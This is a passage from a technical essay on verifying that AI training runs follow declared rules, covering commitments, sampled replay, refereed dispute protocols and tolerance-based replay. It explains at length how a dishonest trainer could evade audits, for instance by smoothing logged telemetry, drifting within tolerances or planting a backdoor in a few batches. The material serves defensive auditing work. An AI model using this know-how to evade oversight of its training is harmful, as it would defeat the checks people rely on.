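The new schemes convince only the workers and assume that the workers follow the rules, which is a further problem for an outside auditor. In EIFL, the workers send their inner products after the server announces its result, so if worker 5 colludes with the server, it can send whatever number makes a false result pass. Signed commitments published before the sum prevent this, and anyone can check them later. According to *SoK*, a scheme called zkFL works this way, and the server proves that it added the values in the signed commitments.

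A dishonest server could leave out worker 3's contribution and claim that the worker had dropped out, so an auditor who expects eight contributions should insist on all eight. The server could also present the correct sum from an earlier step, which *NFSA* (2026) prevents by including the round number in the verification tag.

### Exact integers and rounded numbers

All these checks assume exact sums of integers, while training adds rounded floating-point numbers. In the earlier example with three significant digits, contributions of 1000, 4 and 4 added up to 1000 or 1010, depending on the order. The product of their commitments is a commitment to 1008, so the check would fail in both cases, even though everyone was honest.

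The most practical remedy is to convert the gradients to integers before adding them, so that the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. Each worker multiplies its values by a fixed scale and rounds once. Zhou uses a scale of 2⁴⁰, so 0.4 becomes 439,804,651,110. The integers wrap around at a modulus just above 2⁶⁰, so the sum of the original values can range from about −524,000 to 524,000. With 1,000 workers, that allows each worker a value between about −524 and 524.

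Integer arithmetic increases traffic or reduces precision. Zhou's integers take up eight bytes per entry, four times as much as BF16. Liao and colleagues use 16-bit values, and accuracy on three image datasets fell by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, while training needed 12 to 22 more rounds. Those models were tiny by current standards. OPEN-1B uses 64-bit fixed-point sums for its query gradients, which is better evidence that a language model can tolerate such arithmetic, at least when the integers are long enough.

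A trainer that wants to keep floating-point sums could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it rounded each addition correctly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers proof systems that typically express a computation as additions and multiplications in a finite field, where numbers wrap around, as the integers do modulo 23. Rounding is hard to express this way because it depends on a number's individual bits. Combining 48 contributions to OPEN-1B's gradient takes about 76 billion additions per step, and the proof would have to cover the rounding of each one.

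Another possibility is to accept a small error. The workers would add integer versions of their gradients alongside the floating-point sum. The auditor would check the integer sum against the commitments and accept the floating-point sum if the two sums were close enough. This requires a second reduction, and it lets whoever computes the floating-point sum alter it within the tolerance. In BF16, each addition can be off by up to 1/256 of its result. For the eight workers in the test case, rounding in the seven additions could shift a correct total of 3.2 by at most about 0.09, so a dishonest server could deliberately shift the total by that much at every weight. For a new system, fixed-point gradients seem the better choice, because they leave no tolerance to exploit and need no proof of rounding.

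### When the sum is right and a part is wrong

In the test case itself, worker 5 commits to the same −0.4 that it sends. The committed values add up to 24 tenths, which matches the published sum, so every check on the aggregation passes.

A range proof can at least limit what worker 5 contributes. It shows that a committed number lies between two bounds without revealing the number. One method is to commit to each binary digit separately and prove that each is 0 or 1. For a three-digit number, the auditor then checks that

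C = C₀ · C₁² · C₂⁴

where C is the commitment to the whole number and C₀, C₁ and C₂ are the commitments to its digits, starting with the last. If this holds, the number lies between 0 and 7. To allow negative values, the worker adds a fixed amount first.

Range proofs stop a worker from exploiting the wrap-around, as with the 3 and the 14 that share a commitment modulo 23, and from overwhelming the other seven workers with one enormous value. With bounds of −1 and 1, worker 5 couldn't send −400, but it could still send −0.4 instead of the correct 0.4, because both are within the bounds.

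## Recomputing sampled steps

Worker 5 sent the −0.4, so its signature, its commitment and the sum all check out, but it misreported which batch it used. An auditor can expose this most directly by recomputing the gradient of the declared batch, which gives 0.4. Recomputing every gradient would take about as much computation as the training run itself, so the auditor checks only a random sample, which the trainer must not be able to predict.

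### Sealing the record before drawing the sample

In ReplayAudit, where a client audits a company that fine-tunes a model for it, Xia and colleagues put the events in this order:

1. Before training, the client and the trainer agree on the settings, the starting model, the data and the rule for choosing samples.
2. During training, the trainer commits to every step and saves the full training state every few steps.
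3. After the last step, the trainer seals the record by sending the auditor the end of the hash chain and the root of the Merkle tree. The auditor confirms receipt.
4. The auditor waits for the next value from a randomness beacon, a public service that regularly publishes fresh random numbers. It hashes this value together with the end of the chain and uses the result to pick the steps.
5. The trainer hands over the saved states and the batches for those steps. The auditor checks them against the record, repeats the computation and compares the results.

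If the trainer knew the sample before stage 3, it could compute those steps honestly and fake the rest.

The beacon also prevents the trainer from retrying until it gets a sample that misses every false step. Suppose both parties derived the sample from the record's own hash instead, and the trainer had falsified 100 of 200 steps. A random sample of 10 steps would miss all the false ones only about once in 1,300 times. But the trainer could keep changing one salt, which changes the hash and therefore the sample, until a sample missed them all. A computer could make 1,300 attempts very quickly. With a beacon, the trainer has to submit the record before it learns the random value, so it gets one attempt, provided the auditor accepts only one record.

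In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues drew the random numbers on a local machine after the seal. That is enough to test the software, but it gives outsiders no evidence that the numbers were drawn after the seal. A smaller test, with a run of 20 steps, used a real beacon. The simulated cheat had made up the result of step 7. The beacon's value selected steps 6, 7 and 13, and replaying them exposed the false result.

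An auditor who samples only the steps after a false one finds nothing wrong, because those steps are computed correctly from the false state. In the test case, worker 5's swap leaves the weight at 0.470 instead of 0.460. The next step starts from 0.470, and replaying it from the recorded state gives the recorded result.

### How many steps to sample

Call a step bad if a replay would contradict its record. Let N now stand for the number of steps, k for the number of bad ones and s for the number that the auditor samples. There are C(N, s) ways to choose s steps out of N, and C(N − k, s) of them avoid every bad step. The chance of hitting at least one is therefore

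1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

For example, an auditor can choose 3 steps out of 8 in 56 ways. If 2 of the 8 are bad, 20 of those choices avoid both, so the chance of choosing at least one bad step is 36/56, or about 64%.

For a run of 200 steps with 10 sampled, Xia and colleagues put the chance of catching at least one bad step at 5.00% if the run contains one, 22.83% if it contains five and 40.85% if it contains ten. With a single bad step, the chance is s/N, the share of steps sampled, so an auditor who wants to be 95% sure of finding it has to replay 95% of the run, or 190 steps.

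In a long run with many bad steps, a small sample goes much further. If the auditor samples 3% of the steps, each bad step escapes with a probability of about 0.97, and 100 of them all escape with a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, 95% detection needs a sample in which the auditor can expect about three bad steps. For a run as long as OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, and at the earlier estimate of 15 minutes per step on one H100, the work comes to this:

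| Bad steps | Steps to replay for 95% detection | Share of the run | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76,910 | 95% | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 21,000 | 26% | 7 months |
| 100 | 2,390 | 3% | 25 days |
| 1,000 | 240 | 0.3% | 2.5 days |

Sampling works well for checking whether a trainer broke the rules throughout a run, for example by using a forbidden dataset in every tenth batch, but it is likely to miss a backdoor that took only a few batches to plant.

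These times assume that the auditor receives the training state from just before each sampled step. Gensyn published OPEN-1B's states only every 100 steps, so an auditor checking step 437 must start at step 400 and replay 37 steps. With 2,390 random steps, about three fall between each pair of checkpoints, so the auditor replays about 69% of the run to check 3% of it. Checkpoints every 10 steps would reduce the replayed share to about 15%, but each one holds 16 GB of weights and optimizer values, so storage would grow from 13 TB to 130 TB. For their own fine-tuning runs, Xia and colleagues chose a checkpoint every five steps because they estimated that writing checkpoints would take less than 2% of training time.

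The auditor could instead pick whole stretches between checkpoints and replay every step in them. Replaying 3% of the stretches takes only 3% of the run's compute, but the auditor then has to use the number of bad stretches in the formula instead of the number of bad steps. If a trainer puts all 100 bad steps in one stretch, the auditor has only a 3% chance of finding them.

A low chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. Let P be the chance of detection, G what the trainer gains if it escapes and Λ what it loses if it doesn't. Cheating has a negative expected value when

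Λ/G > (1 − P)/P

If 10 of 200 steps are sampled, the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain when one step is bad, 3.38 times when five are, and 1.45 times when ten are. A contract for a small fine-tuning job could perhaps set a penalty of 19 times the gain, but it is hard to see who could enforce a penalty that large against a company whose model is worth billions.

### Sampling workers as well as steps

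Xia and colleagues derive their formula for whole steps. The extension to individual workers below is a derivation, not a published result. With R workers, a run of N steps contains N × R gradient contributions, which form a grid with one row per step and one column per worker. If b of them are bad and the auditor replays m chosen at random, the chance of a hit is

1 − C(NR − b, m) / C(NR, m)

One contribution takes only 1/R of the work of a whole step. With eight workers and 200 steps, an auditor can therefore replay either 10 whole steps or 80 of the 1,600 single contributions with the same amount of computing:

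| What is bad | 10 whole steps | 80 single contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 5 at one step | 5% | 5% |
| Worker 5 at ten steps | 41% | 40% |
| All eight workers at one step | 5% | 34% |

Recomputing single contributions works nearly as well as recomputing whole steps when one worker cheats occasionally, and much better when all the workers cheat at the same step. A company that owns every worker and wants to hide its cheating in as few steps as possible would have them all cheat at once, so the advantage may be considerable for a regulator.

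The two methods differ more if worker 5 cheats at every step. Replaying any one step is certain to expose it, while checking eight contributions chosen at random exposes it only 66% of the time. The auditor can avoid this lower detection rate by checking the same number of contributions from each worker, at different steps.

Contributions can be replayed individually only if each has its own commitment. A mismatch then also identifies the worker. A volunteer checking a run like OPEN-1B could replay one GPU's contribution in about 19 seconds, instead of spending 15 minutes on the full step.

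The saving in computation disappears if the auditor has to rebuild the weights from an old checkpoint, because each step in between requires every worker's gradients. The trainer should therefore supply the weights from just before the sampled step, and the auditor can check them against the hash in the record.

The auditor also has to check the sum and the optimizer's update separately. Otherwise a ninth machine could add an undeclared gradient to the total, and all eight recorded contributions would still pass. Additive commitments let the auditor check the sum without collecting the gradients. Recomputing the optimizer's update takes little computation, but it requires the summed gradient and the old optimizer values.

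### Letting the trainer's figures guide the sample

Training software normally logs telemetry, such as the loss and the size of each weight update, and a bad step may stand out in it. ReplayAudit uses this telemetry to guide which steps it samples. It scores each step by measuring how far the change in loss and the update size are from their medians, relative to the usual spread, and adding the two distances. The 15% of steps with the highest scores form a suspicious group. About 80% of the samples come from this group, and the rest come from all the steps not yet chosen.

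Suppose that 10 of 100 steps are bad and that 5 of them are among the 15 suspicious ones. Of six samples, five come from the suspicious group, and the chance that they miss all its bad steps is C(10, 5)/C(15, 5), or 8.4%. The sixth comes from the remaining 95 steps and, if the first five missed, has an 85/95 chance of missing too. All six therefore miss 7.5% of the time, which leaves a 92.5% chance of catching at least one bad step. Six samples drawn uniformly at random from the whole run would have only a 48% chance.

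Xia and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion weights for 100 steps. In some runs they quadrupled the learning rate at certain steps, and in another they skipped some of the weight updates. For each case, they worked out how many samples would give at least a 90% chance of a hit, and then timed audits of that size:

| Bad steps | In the suspicious group | Samples, even | Samples, guided | Median time, even | Median time, guided | Change |
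|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a raised learning rate | 2 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| 10 with a raised learning rate | 5 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

None of the skipped updates looked unusual, so the guided audit replayed all 15 suspicious steps without finding any of them and needed 31 more. In the case with five raised learning rates, it used 68% fewer samples but saved only 49% of the time, because the auditor also has to load the model and replay the steps that lead up to each sample. The prototype repeats some of this work, so checking all 100 steps one by one took 395 replayed steps.

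The savings are probably overstated. Xia and colleagues chose the number of samples knowing which steps were bad, which a real auditor wouldn't know. All the timings also come from audits of a single honest run.

A more basic problem is that the trainer writes the telemetry. Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for the bad steps with smoother ones and sealed the record again. None of the bad steps then fell into the suspicious group. In a 200-step run, guided sampling needed 92 samples for a 90% chance of hitting a bad step, compared with 74 for even sampling. Smoothing the figures adds little risk for a cheating trainer, because a bad step already fails if the auditor replays it.

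Anomalies in a training run don't prove cheating. In the OPEN-1B run, the size of the gradient was typically 0.13 but reached 5.78 and 6.88 at two steps. Donaghy and colleagues had programmed the software to skip five updates after any value above 5, so it skipped ten. An auditor who treated every skipped update as fraud would have wrongly accused them.

The auditor can therefore decide whether to accept a record only by replaying steps. Xia and colleagues show this with a 100-step training record for a model with 7 billion weights. The record contained a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor's software sampled ten steps and accepted the first seven, but it rejected the record at step 35, where the trainer had reported an update of size 0 and the replay gave 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

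A cautious auditor would draw enough samples evenly from the whole run to reach the detection probability it needs, and treat any guided samples as extra. The trainer can make the guided samples useless by smoothing its figures, but it can't affect the evenly drawn ones.

### When the trainer disputes the result

A trainer that fails a replay can claim that the auditor made the mistake. A court or regulator then has to find out who is right, ideally without repeating days of computation. If two parties start from the same state and end with different ones, there must be a first operation on which they disagree, and only that one needs to be repeated. Refereed delegation, which cryptographers first developed for ordinary computer programs, is based on this idea. The parties find the disputed operation by comparing hashes, and a referee with little computing power recomputes it.

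*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an early version for neural networks. It is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless someone challenges it. To challenge it, an auditor repeats the entire run and builds a Merkle tree from hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If its root differs from the trainer's, the two compare hashes level by level, following the branch that differs, until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A trainer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

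Recomputing sampled steps only works if two honest parties get identical weights, but their GPUs round differently. Srivastava and colleagues had both parties compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. This usually removes the small differences, but it can fail when the exact value lies almost halfway between two rounded ones. Suppose both parties round to three digits, and the trainer's GPU gives 1.23499 while the auditor's gives 1.23501. The trainer gets 1.23 and the auditor gets 1.24. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor uses that record to round down too.

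The auditor must not copy every rounding decision. If the two GPUs give 1.22999 and 1.23001, both results round to 1.23, but the first rounds up and the second rounds down, so copying the direction would make the results differ. For values this close to a rounded number, the trainer records "ignore" instead of a direction. Each entry is "up", "down" or "ignore", so five entries fit into one byte.

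The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for two small models, ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and GPT-2 (117 million). The compressed logs were 18 to 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 MB for ResNet-50, even though the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions at each step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Later systems have mostly avoided such logs by fixing the order of the arithmetic.

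*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) uses that approach with RepOps, the library Gensyn later used for OPEN-1B. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If their results differ, the method narrows the dispute to a single operation, so the referee never has to repeat a whole training step.

Suppose two trainers run 8,000 steps, and one of them uses an undeclared batch at step 5,437. Each has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps, and sends their hashes to the referee. The hashes match up to step 5,200 and differ at step 5,600. Both trainers repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every twentieth step, which narrows the dispute to steps 5,421 to 5,440. They then repeat those 20 steps and send a hash for each, and the hashes first differ at step 5,437. Each trainer has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the run. Halving the range each time would have taken 13 rounds instead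 of three. Arun and colleagues prefer fewer rounds because hashes are so short that sending up to about 100 at once adds very little overhead.

The referee then looks inside the step. Each trainer lists its operations in a fixed order, including those of the backward pass and the optimizer, with hashes of the numbers that go into and come out of each. The hash of a checkpoint is the Merkle root of this list, so a trainer can't switch to a different list once the dispute reaches this stage. The referee finds the first entry that differs and settles the dispute according to what differs in it:

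- If the trainers list different operations or connect them differently, the referee looks up the correct version in the model's description.
- If the inputs differ, the referee checks which one matches the data, the previous checkpoint or the output of an earlier operation. A Merkle proof is usually enough.
- If the inputs agree and the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operation.

The undeclared batch is a wrong input, so the referee only has to check which batch belongs at that position in the data. Even when the referee has to recompute a single operation, Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

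The trainers do most of the computing, since at least two of them have to do the whole job. RepOps also increased the training time of a Llama model with about a billion weights by 67% on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, and by 374% on an older T4. With the A100 slowdown, two trainers would together use about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. The tests used 32-bit numbers and ran on a single GPU, so they did not include a gradient all-reduce.

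Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee accepts one of their wrong results, and if they all submit the same wrong result, no dispute begins. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) suggest in *Refereed Learning* that such protocols often work without an honest party when both sides are self-interested and their goals conflict. Their protocols compare the quality of finished models, so this is only indirect evidence about training runs.

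Regulators are unlikely to pay to repeat a whole frontier training run, but the dispute method also works on a short stretch of one. An auditor can replay a random sample of steps and, if a result doesn't match, go through the hashes for that stretch with the trainer in front of a referee. The referee can then confirm a real violation with little computation, and an honest trainer can defend itself against a mistaken or malicious auditor.

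### An audit by many volunteers

Donaghy and colleagues want to avoid the limits of sampling by having the public check all of OPEN-1B. Each volunteer would replay and certify some steps until together they had covered the whole run. If every step passed, and each began from the state in which the previous one ended, the volunteers would have verified the entire run. Checking every step this way would expose even a single bad one. However, Donaghy and colleagues don't describe how to assign the steps or check the volunteers.

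With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the run divides into 810 stretches, each of which takes about 25 hours to recompute on an H100. If 810 volunteers each chose a stretch at random, about 37% of the stretches would get no volunteer, and covering every stretch would take about 5,900 random choices on average. Somebody therefore has to assign the work. Gensyn shouldn't do this alone because, as the trainer, it could assign any bad stretches to its friends. A public beacon could assign the stretches instead, once the volunteers have signed up.

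A harder problem is that Gensyn has published the expected hashes, so a lazy volunteer can skip the replay and report a match. An organiser could instead ask two volunteers for something that isn't public, such as a hash of one GPU's gradient at a randomly chosen step. They would compute it independently and commit to their answers before comparing them. The organiser could also include a few stretches with deliberately wrong hashes to see who reports a match. Neither remedy works if the trainer signs up under many false names, because it can give its own volunteers the right answers and tell them which stretches have wrong hashes.

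Reports of a mismatch don't have this problem, because anyone can repeat the step and the dispute method can settle any disagreement. Even a stranger's report is enough to expose a bad step. A report of a match is only as reliable as the person who made it, so detection depends on how many honest volunteers take part. If one of the 810 stretches is bad and each honest volunteer checks one at random, it would take about 2,400 volunteers to find the bad one with 95% probability. Ten trusted universities could cover every stretch by dividing them up, and each would need about 84 days on a single H100 to check its share.

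## Comparing gradients within a tolerance

Without bit-exact arithmetic, an auditor whose GPU rounds differently from the trainer's will find small mismatches throughout an honest run, and has to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

### Distance, tolerance and two kinds of mistake

Let g be the gradient in the record and g′ the one that the auditor computes. The usual distance takes the difference at each weight, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the root:

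d = ‖g′ − g‖, and the auditor accepts if d ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance. For the single weight in the test case, suppose that the declared batch gives 0.4001 on the trainer's GPU and 0.4003 on the auditor's. Rounding then accounts for 0.0002, while the −0.4 from the undeclared batch is about 0.8 away, so almost any tolerance in between would work. But if worker 5 had swapped only one example in a thousand, and that example's own gradient went from 0.4 to −0.4, its contribution would move by just 0.0008, or four times the rounding error.

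Lowering the tolerance reduces misses, where an auditor accepts a false record, but increases false alarms, where an auditor rejects an honest replay. False alarms add up over an audit. If an honest replay fails 0.5% of the time, a trainer that must pass 100 replays has a 39% chance of failing at least one. Auditors therefore set the tolerance well above the errors they have seen in honest runs, which lets a dishonest trainer submit false records that stay within it.

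A swap is easier to detect in a worker's own contribution than in the average. Averaging eight contributions shrinks the effect of worker 5's swap by a factor of eight, to 0.1. If the workers' rounding errors are independent, they shrink only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The swap is therefore about 2.8 times harder to tell from rounding in the average, and with 1,000 workers it would be about 32 times harder. But an approximate comparison needs the gradients themselves, not just their hashes, and few trainers would store every contribution. Most schemes save weights instead, and the auditor replays training from one saved state to the next.

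### How an honest error grows

Over several steps, training can magnify or shrink the earlier rounding errors. Suppose that the trainer's and the auditor's copies of a weight differ by e, and that the gradient changes by h for each unit that the weight changes (h is the curvature of the loss). The two gradients then differ by he, so after an update with learning rate η the copies differ by (1 − ηh)e. Each step also adds a new rounding error r. With a for 1 − ηh, the difference after n steps is

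e_n = a · e_{n−1} + r

Where the loss curves gently upwards, a is below 1 and old errors fade. Where it curves downwards, a is above 1 and they grow. If r is one millionth and every error points the same way, which is the worst case, the copies drift apart as follows, in millionths:

| Steps replayed | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 138,000 |

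To avoid ever rejecting an honest trainer, an auditor must set the tolerance at least this high. Worker 5's swap moves the weight by 0.010, or 10,000 millionths. With a = 1, that is far above the 100 millionths the auditor must allow after 100 steps. With a = 1.1, the auditor must allow 138,000 millionths, so a swap at the last step would pass, although one at the first step would have grown far beyond the limit. With a = 0.9, a swap at the first step would shrink to 0.3 millionths and pass, but by then the weight would be almost correct.

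The trainer can also make the weight drift deliberately. With a = 1 and a tolerance of 100 millionths, it can push the weight by nearly that much in every stretch of 100 steps. The auditor starts each stretch from the recorded state, so the full tolerance is available again each time. If the trainer always pushes in the same direction, the pushes could add up to 0.1 over 1,000 stretches, ten times the effect of worker 5's swap. Honest errors tend to add up to less because they point in different directions and partly cancel.

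### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to settle who trained a disputed model and to check the work of untrusted workers in distributed training. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the training settings, the indices of the examples in each batch and hashes of the data. The auditor first checks that the starting weights look random or come with their own proof. It then finds the largest changes between saved weights in each epoch (one pass through the data), reruns the training steps that produced them and accepts those steps if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

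Jia and colleagues proved that, if each step adds independent noise, the uncertainty about the final weights grows without limit as training continues, so they compared short stretches of training instead of whole runs. They suggested, among other options, setting the tolerance to the average size of a few updates, which seems far too generous. In the test case, an honest update moves the weight by 0.040, and worker 5's swap changes the result by only 0.010. If every weight behaved this way, the swap would pass. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a later summary by the same team, describes a stricter rule that sets the tolerance to about a hundredth of the average difference between two models trained independently with the same settings.

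The original claim was that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. Later analyses found that forged records could pass verification.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The trainer has to show which data produced the model, and not merely that it did enough work. It hands over the data, the settings and the saved weights, and it has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a random seed computed from the dataset itself. For replays, the auditor divides the error by the distance that the weights moved:

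error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

where W₀ and W₁ are the saved weights before and after the stretch, and Ŵ is the auditor's result. This allows the auditor to use one tolerance for large and small updates. In the test case, W₀ is 0.500, W₁ is 0.470 and Ŵ is 0.460, so the error is 0.010/0.035, or 29%. An honest mismatch of one millionth would give about 0.0025%.

Replaying all of the training would take too much computation, so Choi and colleagues added a lighter test for every stretch of training. A model briefly overfits to examples it has just seen, so its loss on them falls more than its loss on held-out examples. The auditor measures this extra improvement between two checkpoints. Half the held-out examples improve less than the held-out median, and about half of any declared examples missing from training should too. If only 10% of the declared examples improve less than that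 median, then at most about 0.1/0.5, or 20%, of them can have been missing. The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation for a run.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. Over 100 steps with eight workers, worker 5's declared batch is only 1/800 of the data, which is far too little for an estimate like the 20% above to show that it was missing.

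### A boundary measured on honest runs

*OVIG* (2026) is an attempt to make approximate replay reliable for companies that pay others to fine-tune their models. The trainer saves its state every s steps, and the auditor replays training from one saved state to the next. The auditor then computes the gradient of the same batch at its own final weights and at the trainer's, and compares the two gradients.

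Comparing gradients gives more importance to weight differences that affect the loss. If the weights differ by 0.01, the gradients differ by about 0.5 where the curvature is 50, but by only 0.0001 where it is 0.01. However, the method may miss a weight change in a flat direction, and it is not claimed to detect changes that leave the gradient the same.

In OVIG, the auditor also sorts the differences and checks them at 23 percentiles, from the smallest to the largest, in both absolute and relative terms. A single distance would not show how the differences are spread across the weights. For example, differences of (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 0, 0, 0) both give a Euclidean distance of 10, though the second pattern looks much more like tampering with one weight. The value at each percentile has to stay below a boundary, which for actual audits is three times the differences measured beforehand by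 replaying a short honest run on several kinds of GPU. The main calibration used nine GPU models from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

Even without this safety factor, honest steps exceeded the boundary at most 0.43% of the time. With it, they exceeded boundaries measured with other data, settings or hardware 0.055% of the time on average. The worst rate was 1.1%, when a boundary measured on mathematical problems was applied to general instructions. At that rate, an honest trainer would fail about one audit in four under one recommended setup, which checks 25 stretches, so an auditor should measure the boundary on the actual task.

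OVIG's tests included dropping one of ten micro-batches, reusing an old gradient, secretly computing with 16-bit numbers and slightly altering the inputs. The auditor detected every case in the stretches of training it replayed. For single-step replays, the average difference ranged from about 700 to 2.4 million times the tolerance boundary.

A harder test gave the trainer full knowledge of the boundary. At each step, it mixed in as much of a second gradient as would still pass, to push the model towards chosen wrong answers. The table shows how many of 100 chosen predictions changed, compared with a check in the style of proof-of-learning that measures the distance between weights:

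| Check and model | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 400 | s = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance, BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Weight distance, Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| Weight distance, ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OVIG, all three models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rows for weight distance show the effect of error growth in practice. Longer replays need a wider tolerance, which leaves more room for manipulation. OVIG resists manipulation at 2,000 steps, so it also needs far fewer resources. For a run of a million steps, saving every 2,000th state instead of every state cuts storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. If five auditors each replay 5% of such a run, training and auditing together take 14% more computing than training alone.

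However, the attack lasted only 100 steps. With Qwen3-4B, the push that passed closed about 0.0014% of the typical gap between the right answer and the chosen wrong one. If such pushes simply added up over a million steps, they would close about 14% of it. Ordinary training might cancel them, or a cleverer attack might do better, so the result doesn't show that slow drift is harmless over a long run.

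### When the tolerance becomes too wide

AFTUNE replays a few layers at a time inside an enclave, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that its errors also grow when a block covers more layers or more steps. For training in BF16, the errors in the recomputed weights were still small, and the changes needed to plant a backdoor or alter a chosen answer were orders of magnitude larger. However, this compares an attacker's whole change with the error in a single block. A trainer that divided its change among thousands of blocks could need a much smaller change in each.

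BF16 did fail in AFTUNE's checks of inference, where the auditor compares activations, the values that pass between layers. Activation changes large enough to alter the model's answer often fell within or near the normal error. With 32-bit numbers, the normal error was three to four orders of magnitude smaller and no longer overlapped with these changes. A tolerance method that is adequate for one quantity can therefore fail for another.

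In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the auditor sets the tolerance from errors measured on its own hardware. It trains a reference model with the declared settings, replays segments of that run and multiplies the largest error by ten. It then replays ten random segments of the trainer's run, each 50 steps long, and divides each error by the distance the weights moved. For a small image classifier whose GPU operations were not repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the auditor accepts an error as large as 84% of the movement it is checking. Worker 5's swap, checked as a single step, has an error of 0.010/0.040, or 0.25, so it would fail at the low end of this range and pass at the high end.

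A similar miss occurred in the tests when a simulated cheat stopped training 35 steps into a segment and fabricated the other 15. The segment passed because its error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65. The check also wrongly rejected 3% of honest runs of the image classifier. But it rejected every run in which the cheat had corrupted at least 10% of the training data or flipped the signs of at least 10% of the gradient values at each step.

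Nguyen and colleagues also tried to judge runs without replay, from logged statistics about each gradient. One of these is the effective signal,

η = (mean of the values)² / (mean of their squares)

The signal η (not the learning rate here) is the squared mean of the gradient's values divided by the mean of their squares. For the gradient (3, 1, 4, 2), it is 6.25/7.5, or 0.83. If a cheat flips the 4 to −4, it falls to 0.03. Flipping a share s of the values at random multiplies the signal by about (1 − 2s)², so flipping 30% leaves about 16% of it. The auditor averages the signal over the run, so one bad step by worker 5 would make no visible difference. The trainer writes these statistics itself, as it does ReplayAudit's telemetry. When simulated cheats copied statistics from genuine training and added a little noise, none of the three statistical detectors did much better than chance.

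SciCheck's replays took under 1.5 seconds per run, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. The models had at most about 500,000 weights. A regulator could hardly train a reference copy of a frontier model.

### Does the match have to be exact?

The argument for exact replay is that an approximate check needs a tolerance above zero, and a trainer who knows roughly what it is can keep each deviation below it while the deviations add up to real harm. The trainer can learn the rough tolerance because OVIG publishes its boundary before training and anyone with several GPUs can measure normal errors. The results for weight distance support the claim that such deviations can add up to real harm, at least when the tolerance is loose. OVIG's results are evidence against that claim when the tolerance is tight,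 but they cover only 100 steps.

The usual objection to exactness, that it adds too much overhead, is serious if replays have to work on any hardware, as in OPEN-1B, but weak if the auditor can obtain the trainer's type of GPU.

Defenders of tolerance also argue that small deviations do little harm. A few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, as in the research that Donaghy and colleagues cite, and this is often raised as an objection. But these examples are not small deviations in this sense, because even if they affect few steps, they can change the gradients at those steps by much more than rounding does. In OVIG's test on Qwen3-4B, altering one input token produced differences about 700 times the boundary. Catching such a change probably depends on whether the auditor replays an affected step, not on whether the comparison is exact or within a tolerance.

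Worker 5 replaced an eighth of the data at one step. The nearest comparison is dropping one of ten micro-batches, which produced differences about 39,000 times the boundary for Qwen3-4B. On this evidence, replaying that step would expose worker 5 even without exact arithmetic.

The number format could change this conclusion. In OVIG's precision test, the declared format was 32-bit, and secretly using 16-bit arithmetic produced differences about 9,500 times the boundary. In most large runs, the declared format is 16-bit. If honest 16-bit replays on different GPUs differed by nearly that much, the boundary would have to be thousands of times wider. The altered token would then pass, and the dropped micro-batch would produce a difference only about four times the boundary. The real effect is probably smaller because two 16-bit replays share much of their rounding, but an auditor would have to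 measure it before relying on a tolerance for a large run.

Exact replay therefore seems the better choice for a regulator that can get the trainer's type of GPU. The regulator can check hashes without collecting the original gradients, rounding causes no false alarms, and the trainer has no allowance for slow drift. Eight organisations that pool different GPUs, however, have to accept either much slower software or a tolerance.

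## Screening contributions from untrusted workers

Eight organisations that pool different GPUs can also judge each contribution without recomputing it, by comparing a worker's gradient with the others or measuring its effect on the model. They can then reject the contribution or limit its influence. This screening takes much less compute than a replay, works despite rounding differences between GPUs, and doesn't require anyone to share a training batch. However, whoever does the screening has to see the individual contributions, which secure aggregation hides.

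### Replacing the average

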